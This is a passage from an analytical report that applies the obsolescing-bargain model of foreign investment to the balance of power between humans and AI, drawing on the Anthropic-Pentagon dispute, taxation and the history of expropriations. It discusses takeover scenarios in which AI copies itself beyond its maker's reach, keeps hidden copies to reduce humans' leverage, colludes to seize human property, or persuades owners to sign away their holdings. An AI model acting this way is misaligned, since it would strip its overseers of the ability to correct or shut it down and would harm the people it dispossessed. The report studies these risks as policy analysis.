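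### Power over companies

Both governments exercised their power over companies. Anthropic has offices, bank accounts and employees whom a court can punish, and it could withdraw both models from use. A company in that position will usually obey. Under the European rules, the Commission likewise makes a request to the provider, which has to act on it or risk a fine.

These cases are therefore good evidence that a government can control an AI system through the company that runs it. They are also fairly ordinary examples of Vernon's bargain, with Anthropic as the investor and the United States as the host, even though Anthropic is an American company. They are much weaker evidence about a bargain between humans and AI, because the models were the asset in dispute and no model tried to stay online.

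If a system instead earned its own income, had people willing to act for it and ran on computers its maker could not reach, an order to the maker would have no effect. The incidents behind the Commission's questions fall well short of this, but they show where the difficulty would begin. If an agent breaks into somebody else's computer while still running on its maker's servers, the maker can turn it off. If it copies itself onto the other computer and runs there, the authorities have to find the copy and persuade or force that computer's owner to act. The Commission sent its questions in October, three months after OpenAI disclosed its breach, which is quick for a regulator but very slow for tracking down software.

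### Whether the host gets stronger after entry

In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the host state gains power over the investor over time because it holds the investor's mine in its territory and because it learns to run the mine itself. Humans may gain little power over AI in either of these ways.

A government has leverage over a mining company because it can threaten a mine the company paid for. It can threaten a company's data centre in the same way, since neither the building nor the money spent on it can leave. But an AI system running there has no investment of its own to lose, because humans bought the equipment. The system may badly need the chips, which gives their owners real leverage over it, but they had that leverage before the system arrived.

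Learning to do without the investor is harder still. A government that seized Anthropic's models and servers could, in principle, keep the models running without Anthropic. In that sense, an AI company is easier to replace than a foreign carmaker, whose know-how is spread among thousands of employees. But the government would still need the AI, because it wouldn't have learned to do the AI's work itself, and its citizens might be losing the skills to do it as they used the system more.

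Mexico's car industry shows how a host in that position can lose bargaining power once investors have entered. Bennett and Sharpe studied the country's dealings with foreign carmakers in 1979. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) summarises their finding that Mexico's bargaining power was greatest at the time of entry, when the companies wanted access to its market and the government could refuse them. The carmakers' power then grew as they built close relationships with local suppliers and with businesses further down the chain. Mexico also wanted the new technology that they kept bringing.

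Mexico still had its legal powers and could presumably have closed a car factory at any time, but by then closing one would also have hurt the Mexican companies that depended on it. Eden and Molot describe something similar in Canada, where Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had bought up all the domestic carmakers and dominated the industry from the 1920s. The government came to treat them as insiders, and a 1965 trade agreement, the Auto Pact, made that status formal.

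AI is becoming part of other businesses too. Anthropic has announced a partnership with the technology company DXC to build its Claude models into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Another partner, Tata Consultancy Services, plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. If a government turned off such a system in five years, some of the first complaints would come from its own banks. Power companies that had built plants to supply the data centres would also complain.

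On this view, the June order is weaker evidence for the host reading than it appears. The government acted when the two models were three days old, before many businesses could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. This corresponds to the moment of entry in the Mexican case, when a host is strongest.

Even so, using the power had a downside. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The source had an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

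Dependence can turn a bargain against the host. Suppose a country produces 100 a year without AI and 150 with it, and the AI's supplier gets nothing if talks fail. In the first year, the country could go back to producing 100. An agreement therefore adds 50, which the Nash bargaining rule splits equally, so the country gets 125.

Ten years later, the country's companies have reorganised their work around AI and many people have forgotten the old methods. A shutdown would now leave the country with 40. An agreement adds 110, of which the country gets half, so it ends up with 95, less than it had before AI. The supplier still gets nothing without the country's consent, and the off-switch still works. The only change is that the country's fallback is worse. The country is worse off than before AI whenever a shutdown would leave it with less than 50.

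The Mexican comparison shows a host losing bargaining power, but a country can do so and still gain from the investment. The figure of 40 is invented, and a careful country could keep its fallback much higher by maintaining older systems and training people to work without AI. That costs money every year and helps only if something goes wrong, so companies will be tempted to skip it. I expect dependence to grow by default, which would make humans a host more like Mexico than Chile.

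### The cost humans can impose

Humans may still have leverage when AI no longer needs their help, just as a host state can block the road to a mine it can't run itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* represents this kind of power as γ, the loss humans can impose on AI if bargaining fails. The paper measures this loss as a fraction of what AI would produce with all the resources at full productivity.

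The earlier limit on AI's independence, θ, came from what humans supply. Adding γ relaxes it. If talks fail, AI now ends up with θ − γ of its full output instead of θ, so the largest share it would give up rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. Humans can therefore keep their old position only if the share they need for it, x_h, is smaller than that:

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The right side adds two kinds of leverage, what AI would lose without human help (1 − θ) and what humans could make it lose (γ). When AI is fully independent, θ is 1 and only γ remains. In that case, if x_h is 0.2, humans must be able to destroy or block more than a fifth of AI's output.

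Whether that cost grows along with AI matters a great deal. Suppose AI's full output is 100 and humans can impose a fixed loss of 30, perhaps by disabling one large group of data centres. Then γ is 0.3, which is enough. If output grows tenfold and the loss stays at 30, γ falls to 0.03. The table shows the steps in between, using Mohseni's formula for the human payoff with s, the productivity of resources in human hands, held at 5.

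| AI's full output | Fixed loss humans can impose | γ, and the largest share AI would give up | Human payoff from that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 150 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Humans lose their old position once output has grown by half, long before the tenfold increase.

The table assumes that AI's growth doesn't make human resources more productive. If s also rose tenfold, from 5 to 50, humans would need only a fiftieth of the resources to be as well off as before. A γ of 0.03 would be enough for that, and the best share they could get would be worth 0.78 again. So a fixed threat can last as long as AI makes people's resources more productive about as fast as it increases its own output. Mohseni doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however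 good the technology becomes.

Humans could also look for threats that grow with AI. Disabling one particular group of data centres is a fixed threat, but the ability to turn off 30% of all data centres keeps γ near 0.3 however large AI grows, provided those centres do 30% of the work. The European fine is also proportional, as a percentage of turnover, but as a rough comparison, losing 3% of output would be far too little when x_h is 0.2. An order to withdraw a model costs a company much more than that, which is one reason governments may want to keep the power to issue one.

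Mohseni assumes that γ will fall as AI becomes more capable, but doesn't derive this from the model. The assumption seems plausible if humans do nothing, because a capable system would have good reason to reduce its exposure. Once θ is 1, AI would be better off without humans. It would compensate them only to avoid damage, so it would gain from every spare generator and hidden copy that reduced the damage. Mohseni recommends preserving humans' ability to inflict damage, since they have no other leverage once AI stops needing them.

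Dependence weakens this leverage as well. If a shutdown would ruin the people threatening it, AI (or whoever runs it) may reasonably doubt that they would go through with it. In the country example, the supplier would lose 55 a year from a shutdown in the tenth year, up from 25 in the first. But the country's own loss would also have risen from 25 to 55, leaving it with only 40.

### Models can move and data centres cannot

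How large γ can be also depends on where AI runs. Anyone with enough computing power and a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, can run a copy. When a company offers a model over the internet and keeps the weights to itself, it can cut off every user at once, as Anthropic did. If Anthropic had published the weights, everyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the model even after Anthropic removed it from its own servers. The Commission's power to request a recall has the same limit, because a company cannot retrieve files from other people's computers.

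The United States briefly tried to control model weights directly. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a Biden administration rule that banned exports of the most powerful models' weights to countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies from approved countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review.

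Unlike a mining company, an AI system can stay mobile after it arrives, because someone can copy it to another country while the original keeps running. Seizing the data centre that runs the original would not bring back the copy. This is probably the largest difference between AI and the investor in Vernon's model, and it weakens humans' bargaining position as the host.

A model copied out of one country still needs chips and electricity, and today people or their institutions own every data centre where it could get them. As long as that remains true, humans as a whole have the authority of a host, even if no single country does. Residents can vote to keep a data centre out of their town, but their bank may still use a model running in another country. Humans could lose their authority as host without AI owning any land, if the owner of the new data centre didn't know the copy was there,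 or knew and was making money from it.

Suppose fully independent AI runs in ten countries, with a tenth of its output in each, and three of them are willing to shut it down. If the work done in those three is lost entirely, γ is 0.3, and humans can keep their old position when x_h is 0.2. If copies in the other seven countries can use spare chips to recover half of that work, γ falls to 0.15, and humans can no longer keep that position at the same x_h.

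## Whether ownership and legal authority outlast usefulness

The Chilean government's orders to a copper company had force because the country's workers, taxpayers and soldiers carried them out, so Vernon never had to ask whether a host state could keep its authority while contributing nothing. Humans who hosted a self-sufficient AI would still have their property and their laws, but AI would do all the work, probably including most law enforcement.

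If humans keep ownership and legal authority after they stop being useful, they can still live well. If both last only while AI needs people or is deterred by the damage people could do, owning things gives humans no extra leverage.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Landowners were once in a similar position. Beren Millidge points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that before the Industrial Revolution they controlled politics and owned nearly all the capital, which was mostly farmland. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had become minor or irrelevant, and in many countries it lost its power peacefully. This happened even though factories, railways and canals needed enormous investment, so one might have expected the people with the capital to end up owning them.

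Part of the reason is that capital changed form. A field's yield varied little, and everyone knew roughly what it was. A factory could fail, but a good one earned far more than a field, and its owner could build another with the profits. People who started with a small loan overtook families that had held land for centuries. Today's owners hold houses, shares and patents. The next equivalent of the factory might be AI systems, the computing they run on, or something nobody has thought of yet.

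Millidge thinks an aristocrat who mortgaged the estate would still have struggled to buy a little of everything, because most of the growth goes to new businesses, and outsiders can rarely invest in those while they are small. Even in Silicon Valley, no fund holds every start-up. The best new businesses often fund their growth from their own profits and hardly need outside investors.

Owners also lose some of the value of their property to the people they deal with. Suppose a landlord rents out every plot for 10. A farmer who makes 11 from a plot keeps 1, while a mill owner who makes 100 from the same plot keeps 90. To capture that 90, the landlord would need to know in advance what the mill will earn, which the mill owner can judge much better. Feudal landlords took nearly everything their tenants produced because farming was so predictable. An AI economy would have many businesses like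 the mill, with earnings that owners can't easily predict. AIs that traded on their own account would therefore build up capital, even if humans began with all of it and bargained as a cartel.

### How fast a small leak adds up

Millidge argues that any leak will eventually dilute the original owners to almost nothing. To see how fast, suppose humans start with all the capital and keep 99% of what their capital earns in each round of growth. The other 1% goes to AIs, which keep all the earnings on their own capital, and nobody spends anything. If each round creates so much wealth that the old wealth hardly counts, the human share is multiplied by about 0.99 every round. If the economy doubles each round, the multiplier is 1.99 ÷ 2, or 0.995.

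| Assumption | Human share after 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wealth swamps old wealth | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Economy doubles each round | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| New wealth swamps old wealth, and humans tax AI's income at 1% | 91% | 68% | 57% |

Dilution is slow if existing owners get 99% of new value, but Millidge thinks their share is below half. At exactly half, under the first assumption, humans would be down to an eighth of all wealth after three rounds.

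The tax has a larger effect than the table shows. Without it, the human share falls towards zero, because AIs keep everything their own capital earns. With a tax of only 1%, the share settles at about half, however fast the economy grows, and with a tax of 50% it settles at about 98%. A government that can tax AIs' earnings can therefore stop the decline.

Tom Davidson, who models the economics of rapid AI progress, doubts that the decline would even begin. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs do earn wages, people can quickly build more computing capacity and run more AIs, so competition could push wages down to the cost of running an AI. If wages stay high, he thinks governments could easily tax them at more than 50%.

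Christiano points out in *Machine intelligence and capital* that whoever produces a machine can own and control it, but nobody can own a person. This is the difference from the aristocrats' case that matters most here. Landowners couldn't own industrialists, so they had to share the gains with them, whereas people can own AI systems, at least under present law. Millidge's history therefore applies best to a world where AIs hold property, or control it so completely that the legal owner makes no difference.

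Humans can also get much richer while their share of the economy falls. In the second row of the table, the economy grows 1,024-fold in ten rounds and human wealth grows 974-fold. If humans kept only half of what their capital earned, they would still be 58 times richer after those ten rounds, with less than 6% of the total. Millidge accepts this, and notes that it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago. But the lord's descendants live in countries run by other humans, who want much the same things as they do. If humans held 6% of an AI economy, AIs could still outbid them for land and energy.

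### States that no longer need their citizens

A tax on AI protects people only if the state collects it for their benefit. States have had a selfish reason to do that. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that a country's power depends on its economy, and that a strong economy needs educated workers with a good deal of freedom. Once those workers are powerful enough, they demand democracy and then vote themselves a share of the wealth.

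If AI does the work, the state can have a strong economy without educated workers. It may not need human soldiers or police either, so it wouldn't have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd. Davidson accepts that states would then have less reason to look after their citizens. But he expects a small group of humans to hold power, rather than all humans to lose it, because the people who formally control the state could keep control if their AIs do what they want.

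Millidge is pessimistic about ownership but expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, because welfare states have been growing. That growth is weak evidence about what happens when human work is no longer needed, because it took place while most adults worked, paid taxes and could go on strike. The governments that supported people who couldn't work depended on people who could, and nobody has yet seen what such a government does when it depends on neither group.

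### Retiring in a country run by AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about AIs' values and more about which laws they obey. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. As a retiree, you would have few skills to offer, so you wouldn't care much whether the locals valued them. You would look for low prices, company you liked and a low risk of robbery, and hardly bother with surveys of the population's values. Similarly, he argues, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, people could live comfortably on their savings.

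The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly compares AIs to taxpayers and humans to pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to old people. Very few would voluntarily give that money to a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. Patel adds that they might stop paying if the rate were 99%, so people should not take nearly everything that AIs earn.

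The comparison shows that a productive group can support an unproductive one for decades without feeling affection for it. But pensioners vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AIs would have none of these reasons to support humans unless people gave them some. Software could also emigrate much more easily than a human worker can. Hanson explains why humans would want robots to share their law, but his retirement example does little to explain why robots that could easily change the law would keep it.

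### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose if property stopped being safe. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them by force. He argues that they refrain mostly because everyone else would then wonder whose property would be taken next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even the winners would find less to buy. He cites Russia after the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial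 output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures don't account for the whole decline.

A rough calculation shows how afraid the AIs would have to be for the argument to hold. Suppose ten equally rich groups of AIs could seize everything humans own and split it equally, but each group would then run some extra risk of losing everything it had. If humans own 5% of all wealth, each group would go from 9.5% to 10%, and would gain on average only if the extra risk were below 5%. If humans own half, each group would go from 5% to 10%, and would gain on average if the extra risk were below 50%.

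In this example, the risk needed to deter the AIs always equals the human share of wealth. Dilution therefore has an unexpected benefit for humans, because as their share shrinks, a smaller risk is enough to protect it. Ownership is least safe early on, when humans still own nearly everything, unless they have some other leverage. The calculation leaves out the general damage to investment and the losses humans could inflict while resisting, both of which would make the AIs more cautious.

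### Whether useful AIs would fear it

Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, objected to Assadi that Alaskans work, and an American in Ohio can imagine being in their place. But if humans produce nothing, he argued, AIs could adopt the rule that anyone useful is safe, and a useful AI would have no reason to worry.

Assadi answers that AIs that are useful today will themselves become obsolete. An AI that had saved money and then fallen behind newer models would be in the same position as humans. It would not want a rule that lets others rob the useless, just as nobody who plans to retire would want one.

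Some AIs might be confident that they will never become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they would still have to consider how other AIs would react. If the best AIs did 60% of the work and robbed humans, the weaker AIs doing the other 40% might expect to be robbed next and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan replied that the best AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, a temptation that human conquerors don't face. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. These answers are plausible guesses, and Assadi presents several of them as guesses.

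Filan also worried about a chain reaction. If 100 AIs each have only a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, and they act independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39%. If one attempt succeeds, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed this was concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

Katja Grace made a similar argument for law before Assadi did, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, and found what may be the argument's weakest point. Grace argues that law protects the weak because most of the powerful have committed themselves to siding with whoever is under attack. A majority that robs one minority becomes a smaller group with a habit of robbing minorities, so many of its members could be next. But if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, the robbery can look like a special case. An AI might conclude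 that AIs rob only humans, and so expect to be safe itself.

Grace therefore thinks humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between humans and robots and the same laws for everyone. The laws in Idaho and Utah that deny legal personhood to AI do the opposite, since they separate humans from AIs, which is the most dangerous place to draw a line. They do have one advantage for human owners, which is that an AI that can't own anything can't dilute anyone's share, at least legally. Assadi's proposal gives up this protection, and he expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property whatever people do.

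### When the argument fails

Assadi says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule about who may own things. Under one alternative, a single AI owns everything. If one system can kill all humans and build whatever it needs by itself, it has no trading partners to frighten. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%, because the supply of chips would stay fixed during such a burst and the AIs would have to generate their own data.

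He otherwise expects AI to gain power gradually, because it is very good at some tasks and poor at others and so will have to work alongside people for a long time. Some of his evidence quickly became outdated. At the start of 2026, he cited AIs that struggled to book a flight. Ten months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

AIs might also become so good at making deals with one another that they no longer need a general rule against theft. They could agree to rob only humans and reliably keep to that agreement. Assadi expects AIs to be better than people at making such deals but still imperfect, because they will have private information and trouble binding their future selves. He adds that a great difference in skill doesn't have to end in robbery. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people, yet it doesn't rob the man selling ice cream on the beach. But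 the ice cream seller is protected by law, enforced by courts and police that are stronger than Amazon, and it is in doubt whether humans would have similar protection from AIs.

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that AIs could respect one another's property, as countries respect treaties, without respecting that of humans. It says property rights depend on who has the power to enforce them. Scott Alexander, a blogger, replied in the comments that money could survive if AIs keep following their makers' instructions, because rich and powerful people would want to keep the present order and nobody would have time to replace it. In that case, though, human property would be safe because the AIs obey, not because they fear setting a precedent.

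### Tasmania and the Cherokee

Tasmania is the worst case Assadi finds in colonial history. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its small population gradually lost many technologies. Europeans arrived around 1800 and found no government they could negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed each other in scattered fights, and the colonists moved the few survivors to another island, where most of them died. Some people today descend from Tasmanian women and the seal hunters who took them as wives.

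Assadi sees two differences between this case and the future he expects. The gap in technology was enormous from the first meeting, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. The first difference is temporary, because AI that keeps improving will eventually open a gap at least as large. So nearly all the protection has to come from the second difference, that AIs will have developed under human law.

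The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States, had taken up modern farming and had a government partly modelled on the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational as well as racist, because other tribes then had no reason to trust American promises and fought harder. He may be right about the effect on other tribes. But the settlers who got the land had little reason to fear that they would be next, because everyone could see who was an Indian and who wasn't. This fits Grace's warning about dividing lines.

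Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which Assadi thinks was economically rational, isn't much more comforting. Jefferson wanted the tribes to farm more efficiently and then give up the land they no longer needed in half-forced sales. Assadi thinks they might have kept about a tenth of it. An AI that followed that example would leave humans their property rights but press them hard to sell most of their property. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't, but these estimates don't include the risk that humans keep only a tenth of their property.

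### Why governments stopped seizing foreign companies

Many developing countries that could seize foreign companies mostly stopped doing so. Seizures peaked in 1975, according to Andersson (1989), in *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries*. They fell to an average of 16 a year in 1977–79 and 2.5 a year in the early 1980s, the lowest since his records began in 1960. Vernon's theory had led people to expect seizures to increase, because governments were getting better at running mines and factories.

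What this means for humans depends on why it happened. The table lists seven explanations Andersson found in earlier work, followed by his own.

| Why seizures fell | What would hold back an AI that could take human property |
|---|---|
| Governments had already taken the best mines and oilfields | Nothing, until little was left |
| Commodity prices fell, so there was less profit to seize | Human property would have to be worth little to it |
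| Companies stopped building where they might lose everything | Humans would have to keep valuable assets out of its reach |
| Governments learned that seizure did not pay | It would have to do better by dealing with human owners |
| Governments found other ways to take the profits | Nothing, though humans would remain the legal owners |
| Companies made their subsidiaries depend on the parent firm | The assets would have to stop working without human help |
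| Loans became expensive, so governments wanted partners to share the risk | It would have to want humans to share its risks |
| Cheap loans made a good reputation valuable, and rival countries stopped seizing | It would have to need the trust of somebody who was watching |

Andersson finds none of the first seven explanations sufficient. Seizures fell in nearly every sector, so a shortage of mines can't explain the decline. Investment continued until after seizures peaked, and inflation-adjusted interest rates were still low when most governments stopped seizing assets. Saying that governments learned seizure doesn't benefit them doesn't explain why it had stopped benefiting them.

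He also rejects Kobrin's suggestion that governments replaced seizure with regulation. Between 1977 and 1982, the share of American-owned subsidiaries in developing countries that had to meet requirements such as minimum exports fell from 11% to 9%, while the share that received incentives rose from 11.9% to 15%. His tax figures are less clear. Among American manufacturers that produced mainly for export, host governments' share of income rose from 35.4% to 41.4%, though their total take hardly grew because profits had fallen.

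Andersson's own explanation starts with the oil exporters, which from about 1974 deposited more money in banks than the banks could easily lend. Many developing countries could suddenly borrow cheaply if they looked reliable, and seizing a factory made them look unreliable. As some governments stopped seizing factories, any that continued stood out, and investors could go to a neighbour instead. A country therefore loses more by seizing factories when few others do, which creates two stable situations, one where many countries seize them and one where few do.

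He tested this on 35 countries, and the results are consistent with his account but don't prove it. Countries whose foreign debt grew most stopped seizing property sooner, and those whose export prices rose most continued longer. Countries with more foreign investment to lose also stopped sooner, but this result was statistically significant only after he dropped three other variables from the model.

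If he is right, a party that can seize assets may refrain for a long time, which is good for humans. But these governments refrained because they wanted something from people who could see what they did. A bank considering a loan to Peru could easily imagine itself in the place of a mining company there. An AI with no further use for human investment would be like a host government that knows it will get no more foreign investment. It would care only what other AIs thought, and they might not see themselves in the humans' place.

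Andersson himself warned that seizures could return once countries held a lot of foreign investment and expected little more. If one country seized investments, others would follow.

### Title, income and decisions

Ownership has at least three parts that can be separated, though most of these arguments treat it as one thing. Title means that the law names you as the owner. Income is what the property pays you. Control is the power to decide what happens to the property, and someone else may hold it.

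*Dos Capital* rightly separates the question of why humans would keep owning capital from the question of why they would keep making decisions that matter. A government that raises a mining tax takes more of the company's income but leaves it with its title and most of its decisions. A pensioner with an index fund has title and income but almost no say in what the companies do. The US government exercised control over two models it did not own when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to them in June 2026.

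Humans will probably lose control over decisions before they lose ownership. Millidge notes that shareholders already have little control over the managers who run their companies, because managers know far more about the business and focus on it full time, while investors spread their attention over many companies. If the managers were AIs that thought faster and worked in industries no human understood, shareholders' control would mostly be a formality. He suspects the point of no return could pass while humans still own most of the economy.

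For a while, humans would still receive dividends and remain on the registers as owners. But whoever makes the decisions can set the dividend, choose the investments and advise the owner to sell. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI could get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding way. It wouldn't have to violate any property rights, so it would set no precedent for other AIs to fear.

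Humans could also keep political control but lose much of their ownership of the economy. If elections still determined who controlled the police, the courts and the tax office, people could own a small share of the economy and live well by taxing the rest. This would be safer than keeping ownership without political control, because a government can tax or take back wealth it doesn't own, while owners who don't control the government could lose their wealth if the law changed.

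India's princes were owners of that kind. Assadi cites the royal family of Hyderabad as proof that conquerors often leave property alone, and the family did keep its lands and titles throughout British rule. It lost them in 1948, soon after the British left and a new government took over.

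## AI is not a single firm

The investor in Vernon's model is a single company that signs the contract and bears the loss if the host takes the mine. This report has so far treated "AI" as a single party to the bargain too, but the word could mean at least four things, which differ in what they can own, promise or withhold.

### Four things "AI" could mean

The most familiar meaning of "AI" is the developer, a company such as Anthropic. "AI" can also mean the model, a set of weights together with the behaviour that training has given them. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, each working on its own task with its own instructions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this spreads the huge cost of training over millions of copies. Finally, "AI" can mean the whole population of systems from rival developers.

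| Meaning of "AI" | What it can own today | What it can promise | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Chips, weights, money | Whatever a company can sign, and a court can enforce it | New models, support, permission for certain uses |
| A model | Nothing | Nothing enforceable, though training makes some of its behaviour predictable | Tasks that its training leads it to refuse |
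| The running copies | Nothing, though a copy may have the use of somebody's account or computer | Nothing, and no copy can bind the others | Work on the task in hand |
| All AI systems together | Nothing | Nothing, because nobody can sign for them | Everything AI does, but only if rival systems stopped at once |

Only the developer looks like Vernon's investor. But AI's independence θ, which made humans redundant, is a property of the whole AI population, because it depends on whether AI from any developer can do without people. The developer can sign an agreement with humans, but the threat to them comes from the growing independence of the whole population. Anthropic, for example, could keep all its promises while AI as a whole stopped needing people.

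### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over how the military could use Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted those terms and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

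That autumn it asked for different ones. Anthropic would have to allow all lawful uses to get a place on a new military AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up those two. Judge Rita Lin describes the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

This is close to Vernon's case of a host reopening the deal after the investor has entered. By then Anthropic had built special models for national security users and gone through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance, and neither would be worth much to other customers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the new platform was also a new deal, for which a buyer may reasonably want new terms.

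On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

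The two threats imply opposite things about who needed whom. A buyer with plenty of other vendors can leave, but one who has to compel a supplier evidently can't. Lin remarked that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, not a danger to it. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic was probably somewhere in between. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company complained that it had to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon banned other contractors from using it.

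Amodei refused on February 26, and Hegseth announced the exclusion the next day. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company turned down a contract term.

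The courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that once Claude is running in a national security system, the company has no access to it and can't see how the military uses it, and that the company's ban on the two uses is only a clause in a contract. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One instance involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix that problem.

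Both descriptions can be right, because the developer and the model are different things. Anthropic can't access a copy on a classified network, but that copy still behaves as Anthropic trained it to. A mining company has to keep its people at a mine to influence how it runs, whereas an AI developer exerts much of its influence through training, before it delivers the model.

The appeals court treated this influence as a security risk. The law covers people who may sabotage a system, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this meant spies and saboteurs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority replied that only Anthropic's actions matter, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading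 makes any contractor a risk if it can enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case and shares her worry.

The government's side has a serious argument that doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to Lin's decision because a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what the system will do. An army can't plan around equipment that might refuse an order, even for good reasons.

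The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Whoever wins, one of the Pentagon's problems will remain because it concerns the model, not the company. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that, setting aside the question of a kill switch, the government would still worry that the model is unpredictable. He added that the AI of three months from now would be totally different anyway, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. A company can promise not to interfere with more confidence than it can promise how its next model will behave, and a promise from today's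 model wouldn't bind its successor. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so changing vendors wouldn't solve the problem.

### When both sides are human

Claude took no part in these negotiations. Hegseth and Amodei were arguing about what some people could use Claude to do to other people. If AI stays a tool, every bargain over AI will be of this kind. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that what matters in that case is how much the people who control the AI care about everyone else.

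It no longer makes sense to ask whether humans are the host or the investor, because humans fill both roles. In this dispute the government was the host and Anthropic was the investor, but most people were neither. The Americans whom the Pentagon might have put under surveillance had no part in the negotiations, and their protection depended on Anthropic's leaders choosing to refuse. Hegseth could answer that an elected government, not a company, speaks for those Americans, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government. But neither man's position depended on anything ordinary people could withhold that week.

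θ is also a worse guide to how safe people are when AI is a tool. If an AI company needs 10,000 employees to keep its systems running, AI still depends heavily on humans, but the company may already be independent of everyone it doesn't employ.

### What competition does to the price of human help

If AI systems instead come to have aims of their own, having several of them ought to help humans, because rival buyers usually bid up the price of whatever they all want.

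Mohseni works out how far. Two or more AIs bid for humans as a partner, and humans can work with only one. The winner gives humans a share x of the resources and produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. A loser keeps everything but has to manage alone, so it produces κθ. Each AI will go on raising its offer until winning is worth no more to it than losing:

κ(1 − x) = κθ, so x = 1 − θ

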